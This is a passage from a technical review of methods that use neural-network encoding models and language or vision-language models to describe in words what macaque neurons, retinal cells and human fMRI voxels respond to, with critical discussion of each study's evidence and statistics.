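Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo at MIT designed images for macaque V4 in 2019, as Neuroscience News reported in *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*. Their models had learned to label more than a million photographs. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a 2023 review, reports that firing rates in closed-loop experiments of this kind matched the models' predictions. But each site recorded in the MIT study probably contained several neurons, so a complicated MEI might have been a blend of simpler patterns that different cells preferred.

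Willeke and colleagues recorded the spikes of more than 1,200 individually isolated neurons in two monkeys. In some sessions they fitted the model straight away, picked the six neurons it predicted best, and showed the monkey those neurons' MEIs on the same day. They matched the cells between the two recordings by spike shape and by responses to repeated photographs. As controls, they used the seven best crops from 5,000 new photographs, with the same size, position and contrast as the MEI.

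This gave 55 neurons from one monkey. On average, the neurons responded more strongly to their own MEIs than to the controls or to MEIs designed for other neurons. The twins predicted responses to these designed and selected images as well as they predicted responses to ordinary photographs, with a correlation of 0.61 between predicted and recorded responses in both cases. However, the twins of the neurons in this check were much more accurate than average, as the average correlation was 0.43.

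Reviewers at *eLife*, which published the work, pointed to the small sample and the use of a single core, and worried that the MEIs might partly reflect ResNet-50 rather than the neurons. The recordings partly address this concern, since an image that reflected only ResNet-50 would be unlikely to excite the right cell. But an effective MEI could still contain details that come from ResNet-50 and don't affect the neuron, and a verbal description of the MEI might include them.

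### Images made from a description

None of these experiments showed an animal pictures generated from a description, and Lad and colleagues tested their descriptions only on the twins.

There is reason to expect the twins to work on generated pictures, because these usually look more like photographs than MEIs do, and the V4 twins worked well on MEIs. An earlier version of the dual-feature paper mentions, without giving the data, that twins fitted only to photographs predicted responses to computer-rendered objects about equally well. However, Cowley (2023), a preprint on compact models of V4 neurons, notes that it is difficult for any one model to predict V4 responses reliably across different types of stimulus.

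The larger problem is that a description has to be right for images where two explanations predict different responses. Suppose a V4 neuron has top images full of wheels. Its MEI would probably contain both a round rim and spokes, and would excite the neuron whether it responded to the rim, the spokes or both. A successful check in the animal would support "wheels" and "spokes spreading from a centre" equally. Pictures of a solid wheel or a spider's web could separate them, but the twin's predictions for those pictures depend on features learned from photographs in which rims and spokes usually appear together. Finding out requires showing the solid wheel to the monkey. Willeke and colleagues have shown that one day is enough to fit a model, make new images and record the same cells again.

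### Neurons with two features

Twins also make it practical to look for the images that a neuron responds to least. Karantzas and colleagues ran 1.2 million photographs through each twin and compared the predicted responses with the neuron's baseline, which is its firing rate during the grey screen before a trial. They then calculated the skewness of the responses:

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^3$$

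Here $r_i$ is the response to image $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation. Skewness is high for a neuron that responds strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest, as a classic feature detector does. Karantzas and colleagues called a neuron non-sparse if its skewness was below 2, the value for an exponential distribution. There was no natural gap at 2, so the cut-off is only a convenience. By this definition, 315 of the 443 V1 neurons and 168 of the 205 V4 neurons were non-sparse.

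Non-sparse neurons tended to have a high baseline firing rate, so their firing could fall as well as rise. The images that lowered it most had a clear theme. A neuron's ten least activating images resembled one another about as much as its ten most activating ones did, according to DreamSim, a model of how similar people judge images to be. The suppressing images differed from the preferred ones in orientation, stripe width, phase or texture in V1, and in contours, textures or combinations of colours in V4.

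Standard models of V1 don't predict this. When the researchers simulated a complex cell, which responds to a striped patch wherever the stripes fall, its least activating images had nothing in common. A simulated simple cell responded least to its own preferred pattern with the stripes shifted.

The researchers also saw no consistent relation between the feature that excites a neuron and the one that suppresses it. We can't infer what suppresses a V4 cell from its preference for, say, curved red edges, so the suppressing feature needs its own description.

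A neuron's most and least activating images together still leave much of its response unexplained. Karantzas and colleagues took 200,000 rendered images and measured how similar each was to these two images. For non-sparse V4 neurons, a linear combination of the two similarities explained 23 per cent of the variance in the twin's responses on average. Replacing both reference images with random ones reduced this to 4 per cent, and replacing only one also made the predictions worse. For sparse neurons the figure was 13 per cent, and only the most activating image mattered. Similarity to one picture is a crude substitute for a good description, so words might explain more than 23 per cent. But the result is a reason not to treat a pair of labels as a full account of a neuron.

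The evidence from the animals is weaker for suppression than for excitation. Karantzas and colleagues looked at the 75 test photographs for V1 and the 150 test images for V4, half in grey and half in colour. For non-sparse neurons, the image with the lowest predicted response tended to push the recorded firing rate below baseline. For sparse neurons, that image could fall almost anywhere in the recorded ranking, because most images left those neurons close to baseline. The team did not show the monkeys the least activating images from the set of 1.2 million.

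They did test those images on a second set of models. For V4, the second model had a different design and learned from the recordings without a pretrained core. It placed the same images at the extremes, so suppression is unlikely to be a quirk of ResNet-50. Since both models learned from the same kind of recordings, they could still share errors, such as those caused by ignoring the previous image. Contrast could also cause errors. The researchers gave all images the same overall contrast but acknowledge that this doesn't fully equalise the contrast that affects a nonlinear cell's response.

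The pattern holds across animals. Extreme images for one monkey's neurons also tended to produce extreme responses in the twins of another monkey's neurons. The team also found non-sparse neurons with two features in three visual areas of the mouse.

### When the effect of a change depends on the picture

Two descriptions would still not be enough for a neuron whose preference changes with the image already being shown. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* (Goldin, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2022) reports such neurons among the ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. Textbooks divide ganglion cells into ON cells, which respond when their part of the image gets lighter, OFF cells, which respond when it gets darker, and cells that respond to both.

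The researchers flashed natural images at isolated retinas from mice and axolotls, a kind of salamander. They showed the same photograph many times and added a different faint checkerboard pattern to it each time. For each photograph, they averaged the patterns, weighted by the number of spikes that followed. If pattern $p_i$ led to $n_i$ spikes, the average is

$$\bar p = \frac{\sum_i n_i\, p_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

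This average estimates which small change to that photograph would most increase the cell's firing. For about 14 per cent of the mouse cells and 17 per cent of the axolotl cells, the best change was to add light to one photograph and remove it from another. For some cells, the best place to make the change also differed between photographs.

A model with one fixed preferred pattern can't do this. If the response is $f(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ is the pattern and $f$ never decreases, the best small change to the image follows the gradient, $f'(w \cdot x)\,w$. Since $f'$ is never negative, the gradient points along $w$ for every photograph. If the response is $(w \cdot x)^2$ instead, the gradient is $2(w \cdot x)\,w$, which reverses when $w \cdot x$ changes sign. This could explain the switch between light and dark, but not the change of place.

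A small convolutional network could reproduce both. Goldin and colleagues trained it only on unaltered photographs, but it still predicted the effects of the checkerboards much better than a model with one fixed pattern. This is further evidence that a fitted network can make accurate predictions for images unlike those it was trained on. The network combined ON and OFF signals, and the switch disappeared when the researchers removed the ON part. They then gave mouse retinas a drug that blocks the ON pathway. In the cells that had switched, the preference for added light almost always disappeared, while the preference for added darkness remained.

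The result counts against describing such a cell by one preferred feature, but it doesn't rule out every short description. The cells that switched still signalled contrast reliably, so "local contrast" might be a good description of a cell for which "light" and "dark" are both wrong. Most of the cells didn't switch, and we can't tell from this experiment how common switching is in V4.

Tests that edit a picture, such as MAIA's addition of a bow tie to a face, measure the effect of a change to one particular image. For cells like these, the same edit could raise the response in one photograph and lower it in another, so a description that passes on one photograph needs testing on many others.

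## Human brain scans: describing voxels in visual and language cortex

Recording from single neurons usually requires surgery, so studies of healthy people rely mostly on functional MRI, which measures responses in voxels. Several teams have used captioners and language models to describe voxels in words. Two of them checked the descriptions against measured brain responses, and one of those two wrote new stories from its descriptions and scanned people again while they read them.

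### What a voxel's response leaves out

A voxel is a cube 1.8 millimetres on each side in the vision studies below and 2.6 millimetres in the language studies, where its volume is about three times as large. Voxels of either size contain very many neurons. The signal is also slow, because blood oxygen peaks about six seconds after the word or picture that triggers it.

A correct description of a voxel can be wrong for every neuron in it. Suppose a voxel contains two equal groups of neurons. Each neuron in one group fires 20 times a second for faces and not at all for food, and the other group does the reverse. In a second voxel, every neuron fires 10 times a second for both. If the signal follows the average firing rate, the two voxels look identical, and "faces and food" describes both. But no neuron in the first voxel responds to both faces and food.

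Averaging can also hide selectivity. If faces excite half of a voxel's neurons and suppress the other half equally, the voxel's signal may hardly change, so its description would leave faces out. This could matter in visual cortex if human neurons resemble the macaque neurons that one feature excites and another suppresses.

### BrainSCUBA: turning a voxel's weights into a caption

*BrainSCUBA* (Luo, Tarr and colleagues, 2023) used the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which four people each viewed 10,000 photographs three times over 30 to 40 scanning sessions. The photographs come from COCO, a collection where every image has human-written captions. The study used about 9,000 photographs per person to fit the models and the other 1,000 to test them.

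The method begins with an encoding model, as the work on digital twins of single neurons does, but a simpler one. CLIP turns photograph $x$ into an embedding $e(x)$ of length 1, and a linear map predicts the response of voxel $v$:

$$\hat r_v(x) = w_v \cdot e(x) + b_v$$

Only the weights $w_v$ and the constant $b_v$ come from the brain data. Because every embedding has the same length, the predicted response is highest when the embedding points in the same direction as $w_v$. The ideal embedding is therefore $u_v = w_v / \lVert w_v \rVert$, which requires no search.

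A captioner that accepts CLIP embeddings could in principle describe $u_v$ directly. But no natural photograph usually has that embedding, and the captioner has learned only from embeddings of real images. BrainSCUBA therefore replaces $u_v$ with a weighted average of the embeddings of two million real images. The weight of image $j$ is

$$s_j = \frac{\exp(u_v \cdot e_j / \tau)}{\sum_k \exp(u_v \cdot e_k / \tau)}$$

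with $\tau = 1/150$. At this setting, an image whose cosine similarity to the ideal is 0.01 higher gets about 4.5 times the weight, so the closest images dominate. A pretrained captioner called CLIPCap, which includes a version of the language model GPT-2, turns the average into a sentence. It can caption all 20,000 or so voxels in one person's higher visual cortex in under an hour on one graphics processor.

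The captions agree with what neuroscientists already knew about these regions. On average, 89 per cent of captions for the fusiform face area and 83 per cent for the extrastriate body area mention people, compared with only 5 per cent for the parahippocampal place area. This confirms that the method finds broad categories, but it is weak evidence that the finer details of a caption are accurate, because "a man on a surfboard" and "a woman at a desk" would both count as mentioning people.

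To test the captions, Luo and colleagues used a text-to-image model to turn them into pictures, then ran the pictures through a second encoding model, built on a different version of CLIP, which predicted high responses. This makes it unlikely that the result depends on some quirks specific to the first model. However, the second model was trained on the same brain recordings, and they did not scan anyone viewing the pictures.

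Luo and colleagues' most interesting finding, that the body area contains two clusters of voxels, has better support. Among captions that mentioned people, 72 per cent in the first cluster mentioned more than one person, compared with 31 per cent in the second. The team then took the 100 photographs that had produced the strongest measured responses in each cluster and asked ten people to compare them. In 78 to 91 per cent of answers, depending on whose brain responses were used to select the photographs, people judged that the first cluster's photographs showed more people. The difference in the captions was therefore also present in the measured responses.

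### LaVCa: from top images to keywords to a sentence

BrainSCUBA blends many images into one embedding before it writes anything. If a voxel responds to two unrelated things, the blend may resemble neither, or the caption may mention only one. Matsuyama, Nishimoto and Takagi (2025), in *LaVCa*, keep the images separate for longer, much as Describe-and-Dissect does for artificial neurons:

1. A linear map from CLIP embeddings predicts each voxel's response, and the program selects the 50 images with the highest predictions from 1.7 million.
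2. MiniCPM-V, a model that handles images and text, captions each one.
3. GPT-4o reads the captions and extracts five concepts they have in common. The program drops any concept whose CLIP text embedding is too far from the voxel's weights.
4. A pretrained "Sentence Composer" strings the remaining keywords together and edits them into a sentence, one position at a time.

At each position, the composer can keep a word, replace it or insert another. It scores a candidate word $m$ by

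$$S(m) = 0.2\,\log P(m) + 0.2\,\bar c(m) + 1.2\,\cos(t_m, w_v)$$

Here $P(m)$ is the probability a language model assigns to the word at that position, $\bar c(m)$ is the word's average similarity to the image captions, and $t_m$ is its CLIP text embedding. The last term has the largest coefficient, so the voxel's fitted weights influence the wording as well as the choice of images.

In both methods, the only part fitted to the brain is the linear map.

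| Step | BrainSCUBA | LaVCa | Fitted to brain data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image features | CLIP | CLIP | No |
| Predicted response | Linear map | Linear map | Yes |
| Images behind the description | Weighted average of 2 million | Top 50 of 1.7 million | No, but the fitted map selects or weights them |
| Wording | CLIPCap | MiniCPM-V, GPT-4o, Sentence Composer | No, but LaVCa uses the fitted weights to filter and choose words |

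One control suggests that the encoding model improves the descriptions. Matsuyama and colleagues also wrote descriptions from the human captions of the photographs that had produced each voxel's strongest measured responses. These descriptions were less accurate. For one participant, the score on the test described below fell from 0.218 to 0.094. A single measured response is noisy, and a fitted model smooths out some of the noise. But the control also had far fewer images to choose from and did not use the voxel's weights in the later steps, so the encoding model may not account for the whole difference.

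### Testing the captions on measured responses

LaVCa's main test uses the 1,000 photographs held out from fitting. For each voxel, a language model called Sentence-BERT is used to measure how similar the voxel's description is to the human caption of each photograph. If the description is right, photographs whose captions are more similar to it should produce stronger responses. The score is the rank correlation between these similarities and the responses measured in the scanner. It includes photographs that did not activate the voxel as well as those that did.

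This table gives the average score for each participant's 5,000 best-predicted voxels. Participants are numbered as in the dataset. The last row shows how well the encoding model predicts the responses directly, without words.

| | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 5 | Participant 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled LaVCa descriptions | 0.007 | 0.058 | 0.068 | 0.009 |
| BrainSCUBA | 0.207 | 0.251 | 0.264 | 0.182 |
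| LaVCa, one keyword, no composer | 0.205 | 0.250 | 0.272 | 0.186 |
| LaVCa | 0.246 | 0.287 | 0.306 | 0.218 |
| Encoding model | 0.501 | 0.524 | 0.570 | 0.421 |

LaVCa scores higher than BrainSCUBA for all four people. Its lead is smaller when a text-to-image model turns each description into a picture and CLIP compares the picture with the photographs. This second comparison is useful because Sentence-BERT might give LaVCa's longer sentences higher scores for their style. However, the BrainSCUBA scores come from a reimplementation, because the original code was not available when Matsuyama and colleagues began their project.

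A single LaVCa keyword scored about as well as a whole BrainSCUBA sentence. The choice of captioner made little difference. On participant 1, MiniCPM-V scored 0.246 and the older BLIP scored 0.242. Using the top 5 images instead of the top 50 lowered the score only to 0.239. So most of a description's accuracy seems to come from identifying the main subject correctly.

The encoding model's correlation is about twice LaVCa's, which suggests that LaVCa's descriptions capture only about a quarter of the variation that the encoding model predicts. Some of the loss must come from the test, which crudely predicts responses from the similarity between two sentences. A person who read the description might predict the responses better.

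LaVCa also used a larger vocabulary, an average of 16,922 different words across each participant's voxels, compared with 3,193 for BrainSCUBA. A large vocabulary does not show that the descriptions are accurate. Copying the caption of each voxel's top image used 13,959 words but scored 0.224 on average, below LaVCa's 0.264.

Shuffling descriptions across the whole visual cortex is an easy baseline to beat, because it often assigns a description of faces to a voxel that responds most to places. Matsuyama and colleagues ran a harder test by shuffling descriptions only among voxels in the same region. In the parahippocampal place area, the average score fell from 0.213 to 0.151, so another voxel's description scored about 70 per cent as high as the voxel's own. The descriptions there presumably capture mainly that the voxels respond to places. In the occipital face area, the score fell from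 0.095 to 0.028, which is better evidence that descriptions capture differences between voxels in the same region.

But the original score in the face area was low. Matsuyama and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the captioner tends to write "face" or "person" and leave out eyes and noses.

LaVCa was less accurate on a second dataset, BOLD5000, in which four other people viewed about 5,000 images. About 40 per cent of voxels had scores significantly above chance. The encoding model's average correlation also fell, from 0.504 to 0.302, so noisier or scarcer recordings probably explain much of LaVCa's lower accuracy.

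### Does rank correlation suit voxels?

Rank correlation replaces each number by its place in the order before calculating the correlation. This is a problem for a neuron that is almost always silent. If tiny random differences separate the images that don't activate it, their ranks are random too, and they far outnumber the images that matter. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to a share $p$ of images, and its responses to the rest are noise. A perfect yes-or-no description then gets a rank correlation of only about

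$$\rho \approx \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

For a neuron active on one image in a thousand, this is 0.05. Ordinary correlation would be close to 1 if the noise were small, and it passed the earlier sanity checks on measures.

The problem should be much milder for voxels. A voxel pools neurons with different preferences, so its response tends to vary across all the photographs instead of staying at zero for nearly all of them. The formula gives 0.52 when $p$ is 0.1 and 0.87 when $p$ is 0.5. Rank correlation also limits the influence of occasional extreme values, which helps with noisy scans. It may still give too low a score to descriptions of voxels that prefer something rare in the test photographs.

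A more general drawback is that ranks discard the size of a response. A tiny difference in a voxel's response to two photographs with adjacent ranks counts as much as a large one. LaVCa's scores therefore measure whether a description predicts which photographs produce stronger responses, but not how much stronger those responses are.

### Several concepts in one voxel

LaVCa's description of one voxel in the occipital face area is "A food packaging features a smiling person and a cartoon character". Matsuyama and colleagues take such descriptions as a sign that single voxels encode several distinct concepts. But LaVCa prompts GPT-4o for five distinct concepts however many the voxel encodes, which makes such descriptions more likely. The scores offer some support for more than one concept per voxel. For participant 1, the score rose from 0.237 with one extracted keyword to 0.246 with five,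 then fell to 0.241 with ten.

Even if a voxel does respond to several things, we can't conclude that its individual neurons do. The two groups of neurons in the first example would give the same result even if none of the neurons were polysemantic.

Patterns across many voxels may separate signals that are mixed together in a single voxel. Suppose that faces activate one population of neurons, with activity $f$, and food activates another, with activity $g$. One voxel's response is $0.8f + 0.2g$ and its neighbour's is $0.2f + 0.8g$. Both respond to faces and food, but subtracting a quarter of the second voxel's response from the first leaves $0.75f$, which depends only on faces.

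*BrainExplore* (2025) applies this idea to whole regions of visual cortex. It learns a set of component patterns $p_1, p_2, \dots$ for each region, so that a weighted sum of them approximates the region's response to any image:

$$y(x) \approx \sum_j z_j(x)\, p_j$$

Here $y(x)$ lists the responses of all the region's voxels, and $z_j(x)$ is the strength of pattern $j$. The method then describes patterns in words, whereas BrainSCUBA and LaVCa describe voxels. It found thousands of interpretable patterns. Sparse autoencoders, one of the ways it learns patterns, revealed some visual representations that the other ways of splitting the activity did not.

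Describing patterns across voxels instead of single voxels is like describing directions in an artificial network instead of single neurons, except that in fMRI some of the mixing of signals comes from the scanner. Even a pattern that cleanly separates faces from food would identify at best a population of cells, and its description would not apply to any individual cell.

### Sentences, nouns and visual cortex

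All these methods assume that words can capture what visual cortex responds to. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea by using captions of photographs to predict the brain responses of all eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset. They turned the human-written captions into embeddings with the language model MPNet and fitted a linear map from the embeddings to each voxel's response. Although MPNet, unlike CLIP, has learned only from text, the map predicted responses across much of the visual system, with an accuracy close to the agreement between one person's responses and the average of the others'.

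The fitted map could also take new sentences as input. It predicted stronger responses in face and body areas for sentences like "Man with a beard smiling at the camera", and in place areas for sentences about landscapes.

Language models may be able to predict visual cortex activity from a scene's caption because visual cortex represents the scene in a form similar to a sentence, including how the things in it relate to one another. A simpler explanation is that the caption works as a list of objects. Conwell and colleagues (2025) favour something close to the second view and attribute the models' success almost entirely to nouns.

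Doerig and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to test the contribution of nouns. For every pair of photographs, they calculated how different the brain responses were and how different the text embeddings were, then correlated the two sets of differences. Embeddings of the full captions matched the brain responses significantly better than embeddings of the nouns alone in every region tested except early visual cortex. They also did better than embeddings of the verbs alone, embeddings of a list of object categories, and the average of the embeddings of the individual words.

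These controls are evidence against an account based on nouns alone, but they don't support a role for grammar. When Doerig and colleagues scrambled the word order of the captions, the new embeddings correlated at 0.91 with the originals and matched brain activity about as well. For MPNet, the benefit of a full caption seems to come from having all its words together, not from their order. "Dog chases man" and "man chases dog" would probably get similar embeddings, although they describe different scenes.

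The two positions may also be closer than they seem, because a full caption can be significantly more accurate than its nouns alone even if the nouns supply most of the accuracy. LaVCa's results are consistent with this, since one keyword achieves most of the full description's score.

Neither position requires visual cortex to use language. A photograph of a kitchen determines both what people write about it and how a viewer's brain responds, so the two will be related even if the brain's response involves no words. That relation is enough for describing voxels. Features that captions rarely mention, such as the curvature of an edge or the width of stripes, are harder to describe, and they matter most in the early and middle stages of vision.

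### Summarize and Score: describing a function of text

Voxels that respond to language allow a more direct approach, because the stimulus is already made of words. *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Summarize and Score (SASC), which can describe any function that turns text into a number, such as part of a language model or an encoding model of a voxel.

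SASC first runs many phrases of one to three words through the function and finds those with the highest outputs. A language model reads a sample of these and proposes several descriptions. For one voxel, the top phrases included "sliced cucumber", "cut the apples" and "sauteed shiitake", and the description was "food preparation".

To choose between the candidates, the language model writes new phrases that fit each description and others that don't. If $T^+$ and $T^-$ are these two sets, $f$ is the function and $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of its output, the score is

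$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sigma_f}\left(\frac{1}{|T^+|}\sum_{t \in T^+} f(t) - \frac{1}{|T^-|}\sum_{t \in T^-} f(t)\right)$$

This is much like the mean activation difference in the CoSy benchmark, but with phrases instead of pictures. Neither measure penalises a description for being too narrow.

Singh and colleagues applied SASC to 1,500 voxels from three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories. The average score was 1.27 standard deviations. This shows that the descriptions fit the encoding models, but not necessarily the brain. Phrases of up to three words also can't reveal responses that depend on a longer passage, such as a response to the end of a joke.

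### Generative causal testing: back to the scanner

*Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024) then tested such descriptions on the same three people. GPT-4 wrote stories in which each paragraph was about one voxel's description, and the participants read them in the scanner. *Nature Neuroscience* has accepted the paper, according to Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments*.

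The team began with 500 well-predicted voxels per person and fitted two encoding models to each voxel, one using features from the language model LLaMA and the other using features from OPT. A stability score measured how closely the two encoding models agreed on which phrases activate the voxel. From each person's 40 most stable voxels, the team picked 17 with varied descriptions. The resulting 51 voxels were therefore among the easiest to describe.

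For each voxel, the measure of success is its average response to its own paragraph minus its average response to the other 16. If $\bar r_{v,j}$ is the average response of voxel $v$ to the paragraph written for voxel $j$, and there are $n$ paragraphs, then

$$d_v = \bar r_{v,v} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne v} \bar r_{v,j}$$

The response was higher for the voxel's own paragraph in 41 of the 51 cases. The increase averaged 0.198 standard deviations and was statistically significant in each of the three people. The team estimates that the largest possible increase was typically between 0.4 and 0.7.

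One participant read six stories, while the others read two. For that participant, the results varied widely between single voxels. This table compares the increase that the encoding model predicted with the increase measured in the scanner, in standard deviations, for 7 of the 17 voxels.

| Description | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 3.43 | 0.79 |
| Food preparation | 1.61 | 0.60 |
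| Locations | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| Birthdays | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Time | 2.25 | 0.16 |
| Hair and clothing | 1.30 | −0.10 |
| Surprise | 1.38 | −0.14 |
| Average of all 17 | 1.49 | 0.26 |

All 17 descriptions passed the test on the model, but 3 failed in the brain. The average measured increase was less than a fifth of the predicted increase. Random noise doesn't lower an average, so the encoding models must have overestimated the responses. Antonello and colleagues explain that a paragraph packed with one theme is unlike the podcasts the models learned from, which leads to extreme predictions. The same could happen when a model of a visual neuron receives pictures generated from the neuron's description.

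Among these 17 voxels, those with larger predicted increases still tended to have larger measured increases, with a correlation of 0.67. The average correlation across all three people was weaker, at 0.19.

To find out why some descriptions failed, the team checked whether the paragraphs matched their descriptions. They did, and how closely they matched was unrelated to success. The paragraphs also activated the encoding models as intended, so the team concludes that most failures come from inaccurate encoding models. The stability score best predicted success, which suggests an easy check for other methods. A researcher could fit a second model with different features to the same recordings and distrust any description on which the two models differ.

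The story experiment tested slightly more than the descriptions, because the prompt for each paragraph also included some of the phrases that had activated the voxel's model. A fairer test uses other voxels that had the same description but supplied no phrases. Their responses also rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for the target voxels, so the descriptions alone account for most of the effect.

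The descriptions still worked when listening was replaced with reading. One participant also heard five of the stories in a synthetic voice, and the effect was slightly smaller but still significant. These results suggest that the descriptions capture something about meaning rather than sound.

### Telling neighbouring regions apart

Antonello and colleagues also described whole regions, including three known to respond to places: the retrosplenial cortex, the parahippocampal place area and the occipital place area. Stories written for any one of these three activated all of them, so the descriptions were true but could not distinguish the regions.

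The team then looked for descriptions that should activate one of the three areas but not the other two. In one participant, "location names" worked for the retrosplenial cortex and "unappetizing foods" worked for the parahippocampal place area. The method failed for the occipital place area, because stories about spatial positions and directions activated all three areas. In a second participant, it worked for all three. Microsoft Research reports that the method "teased the three apart", but it fully did so in only one of these two participants.

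"Unappetizing foods" is a strange label for a place area. It passed the test because the area responded to such foods more than its neighbours did, but "scenes and settings" describes the area's responses much better. The correct description depends on whether the goal is to predict the area's overall selectivity or how it differs from the areas around it.

A search for small specialised regions in prefrontal cortex gave less consistent results. The team divided it into hundreds of regions and kept those with stable descriptions, such as "dialogue" or "time". New stories significantly activated 47 of the 73 regions kept in one person, but only 21 of 128 in another. Some of the activated regions lay in similar places in both people, which makes them more credible.

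### More than one description per voxel

A successful story shows that a description names something that activates a voxel, but the voxel may also respond to other things. Antonello and colleagues compared their full encoding models with simpler ones that used only the answer to one yes-or-no question about the text, choosing the best of 606 questions for each voxel. The average correlation with measured responses was 0.056 for the single-question models and 0.104 for the full models. As with LaVCa in visual cortex, the simple description reached about half the full model's correlation.

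They also wrote stories for two different descriptions of the same voxel, and usually only one description's stories raised the voxel's response. They attribute this to SASC's reliance on the top phrases and suggest summarising a wider range of inputs, as PRISM does for neurons in language models.

A successful scanner test also doesn't show how broad a description should be. One voxel's description was "birthdays", and its response rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the participant read a paragraph about birthdays. Antonello and colleagues doubt that any part of the cortex is devoted to birthdays and think "social gatherings" is more plausible. The birthday paragraph fits both descriptions, so this test can't distinguish between them. Researchers could do so by scanning the participant reading a paragraph about a wedding or a dinner party.

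## Macaque V1 and V4: describing single recorded neurons

A voxel's description covers many neurons, but electrodes can record one neuron at a time. In May 2026, Lad and colleagues used such recordings to write descriptions of 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4. Their steps closely follow Describe-and-Dissect, which they cite as "potentially applicable to biological systems". They tested each description by generating images from it and checking whether the images drove the neuron's digital twin to an extreme response. Almost all descriptions of what excites a neuron passed this test, as did almost all descriptions of what suppresses a V4 neuron. More than 40% of the descriptions of what suppresses a V1 neuron failed.

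### One V4 neuron, step by step

One of the V4 neurons responds to things that look like eyes. Its digital twin predicts a response to each of 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and the program keeps the 15 with the highest predictions. For non-sparse neurons, whose firing can fall well below baseline as well as rise above it, the program also keeps the 15 with the lowest. The program gives all the photographs the same overall contrast within the neuron's receptive field, so that the ranking depends mostly on what they show.

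Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model that handles images and text, then writes a paragraph about each photograph. A black border hides everything outside a circle. The prompt is to describe only what is inside the circle, in enough detail to recreate the image from the text, including exact shades, materials, proportions and shadows.

To check the captions, Lad and colleagues used Imagen 4.0, a Google text-to-image model, to redraw photographs from their captions. A redrawn car wheel kept its orange colour and overall shape, and a German shepherd kept its pose. The redrawn images were much more similar to their originals than to random photographs, as measured by DINOv3 embeddings. A caption that only named the object would probably pass this test too, so the result is weak evidence that the captions capture finer properties, such as the curvature of an edge, that a V4 cell may respond to.

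Gemini then reads the 15 captions and writes one paragraph describing the feature that drives the neuron, what can vary without reducing the response, and the feature's location, size, colour and contrast with the background. Gemini is prompted to use concrete visual terms, such as "a thin curved metallic edge" instead of "a tool". For this neuron, it described a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like feature.

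Gemini turns the description into 15 detailed prompts, which keep the main feature and vary the features described as variable. Imagen generates one picture from each prompt. The pictures for the eye neuron showed round, glossy shapes with bright highlights on organic backgrounds. They looked much like the original photographs but did not show the full range of background colours that the neuron tolerates.

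Finally, the program tries many versions of each picture, rotated by any angle, resized by up to 10 per cent and shifted by up to 1.5 per cent of the image's width or height. It keeps the version with the highest predicted response, or the lowest for a suppressing description. The score is the percentile of that response among the twin's responses to the 1.2 million photographs.

### Changes from Describe-and-Dissect

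This table matches the steps with those of Bai and colleagues.

| Step | Describe-and-Dissect | Lad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron's activity | Measured in the network | Predicted by the twin |
| Images searched | ImageNet's validation images and Broden, plus crops | 1.2 million ImageNet photographs |
| Images described | The most activating | The 15 most activating and, for non-sparse neurons, the 15 least |
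| Captions | One short caption each, from BLIP | One detailed paragraph each, from Gemini 3.0 Pro |
| Description | Five candidates of one to five words, from GPT-3.5 Turbo | One paragraph for each end of the response range, from Gemini 3.0 Pro |
| Test images | Ten per candidate, from Stable Diffusion | Fifteen per description, from Imagen 4.0 |
| Adjustment of test images | None | Rotation, shift and change of size |
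| Purpose of the test | Choosing among the candidates | Scoring the only description |

Describe-and-Dissect uses the generated images to choose a description, whereas Lad and colleagues write just one and use the images only to score it. Their score therefore isn't inflated by picking the best of several candidates on the same test, but a bad description goes uncorrected. They call the procedure a closed loop because the description returns to the twin as images, though they acknowledge that the test results don't change the wording. An agent could use those results to revise the description, as MAIA does for artificial neurons. Lad and colleagues, whose team includes Rott Shaham, who led the work on MAIA, propose this as the next step.

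The descriptions of suppression are new as well, since the vision methods in earlier sections describe only what raises a neuron's activity.

Lad and colleagues added the spatial search because vision-language models are poor at specifying a feature's position and angle. The search tries every angle, so the test can't check whether a description of a V1 cell gets the orientation right, which is among the most important things to get right. If a description said "vertical stripes" and the cell preferred horizontal ones, the search would turn the picture by 90 degrees and the description would pass. The test can still check the width and contrast of the stripes.

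Lad and colleagues write that Gemini looks for features that distinguish the most activating images from the least activating ones. However, the prompt in their appendix contains only one set of captions, and they write in a figure caption that the pipeline summarises each set separately. If it does, Gemini has no information about whether a feature shared by the 15 images is also common in other photographs. MILAN and CLIP-Dissect correct for this by subtracting a term for generic descriptions, but this pipeline has no such correction.

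The other choice is to compare captions instead of images. Lad and colleagues argue that current models find common features more reliably in text than in a large set of images. They may be right, but they don't report trying to give a model the images directly. When Bai and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, an older model, it often performed about as well as their two-step version.

It is also unclear how stable the descriptions are. Lad and colleagues call the pipeline deterministic, but they ran Gemini at a temperature of 1, where the same prompt normally gives different wording each time. They did not systematically test how much the prompt's wording matters. Running the describing step ten times per neuron would show which parts of a description recur.

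### Results on the twins

The table gives the percentage of neurons for which the pictures reached each threshold. The last column gives this percentage for random photographs, which went through the same search over angle, size and position.

| Area and direction | Threshold | Neurons | From descriptions | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | Above 90th percentile | 205 | 99.5% | 33.2% |
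| | Above 95th | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| | Above 99th | 205 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppressing | Below 10th | 166 | 99.4% | 45.2% |
| | Below 5th | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| | Below 1st | 166 | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, exciting | Above 90th | 438 | 98.4% | 43.1% |
| | Above 95th | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
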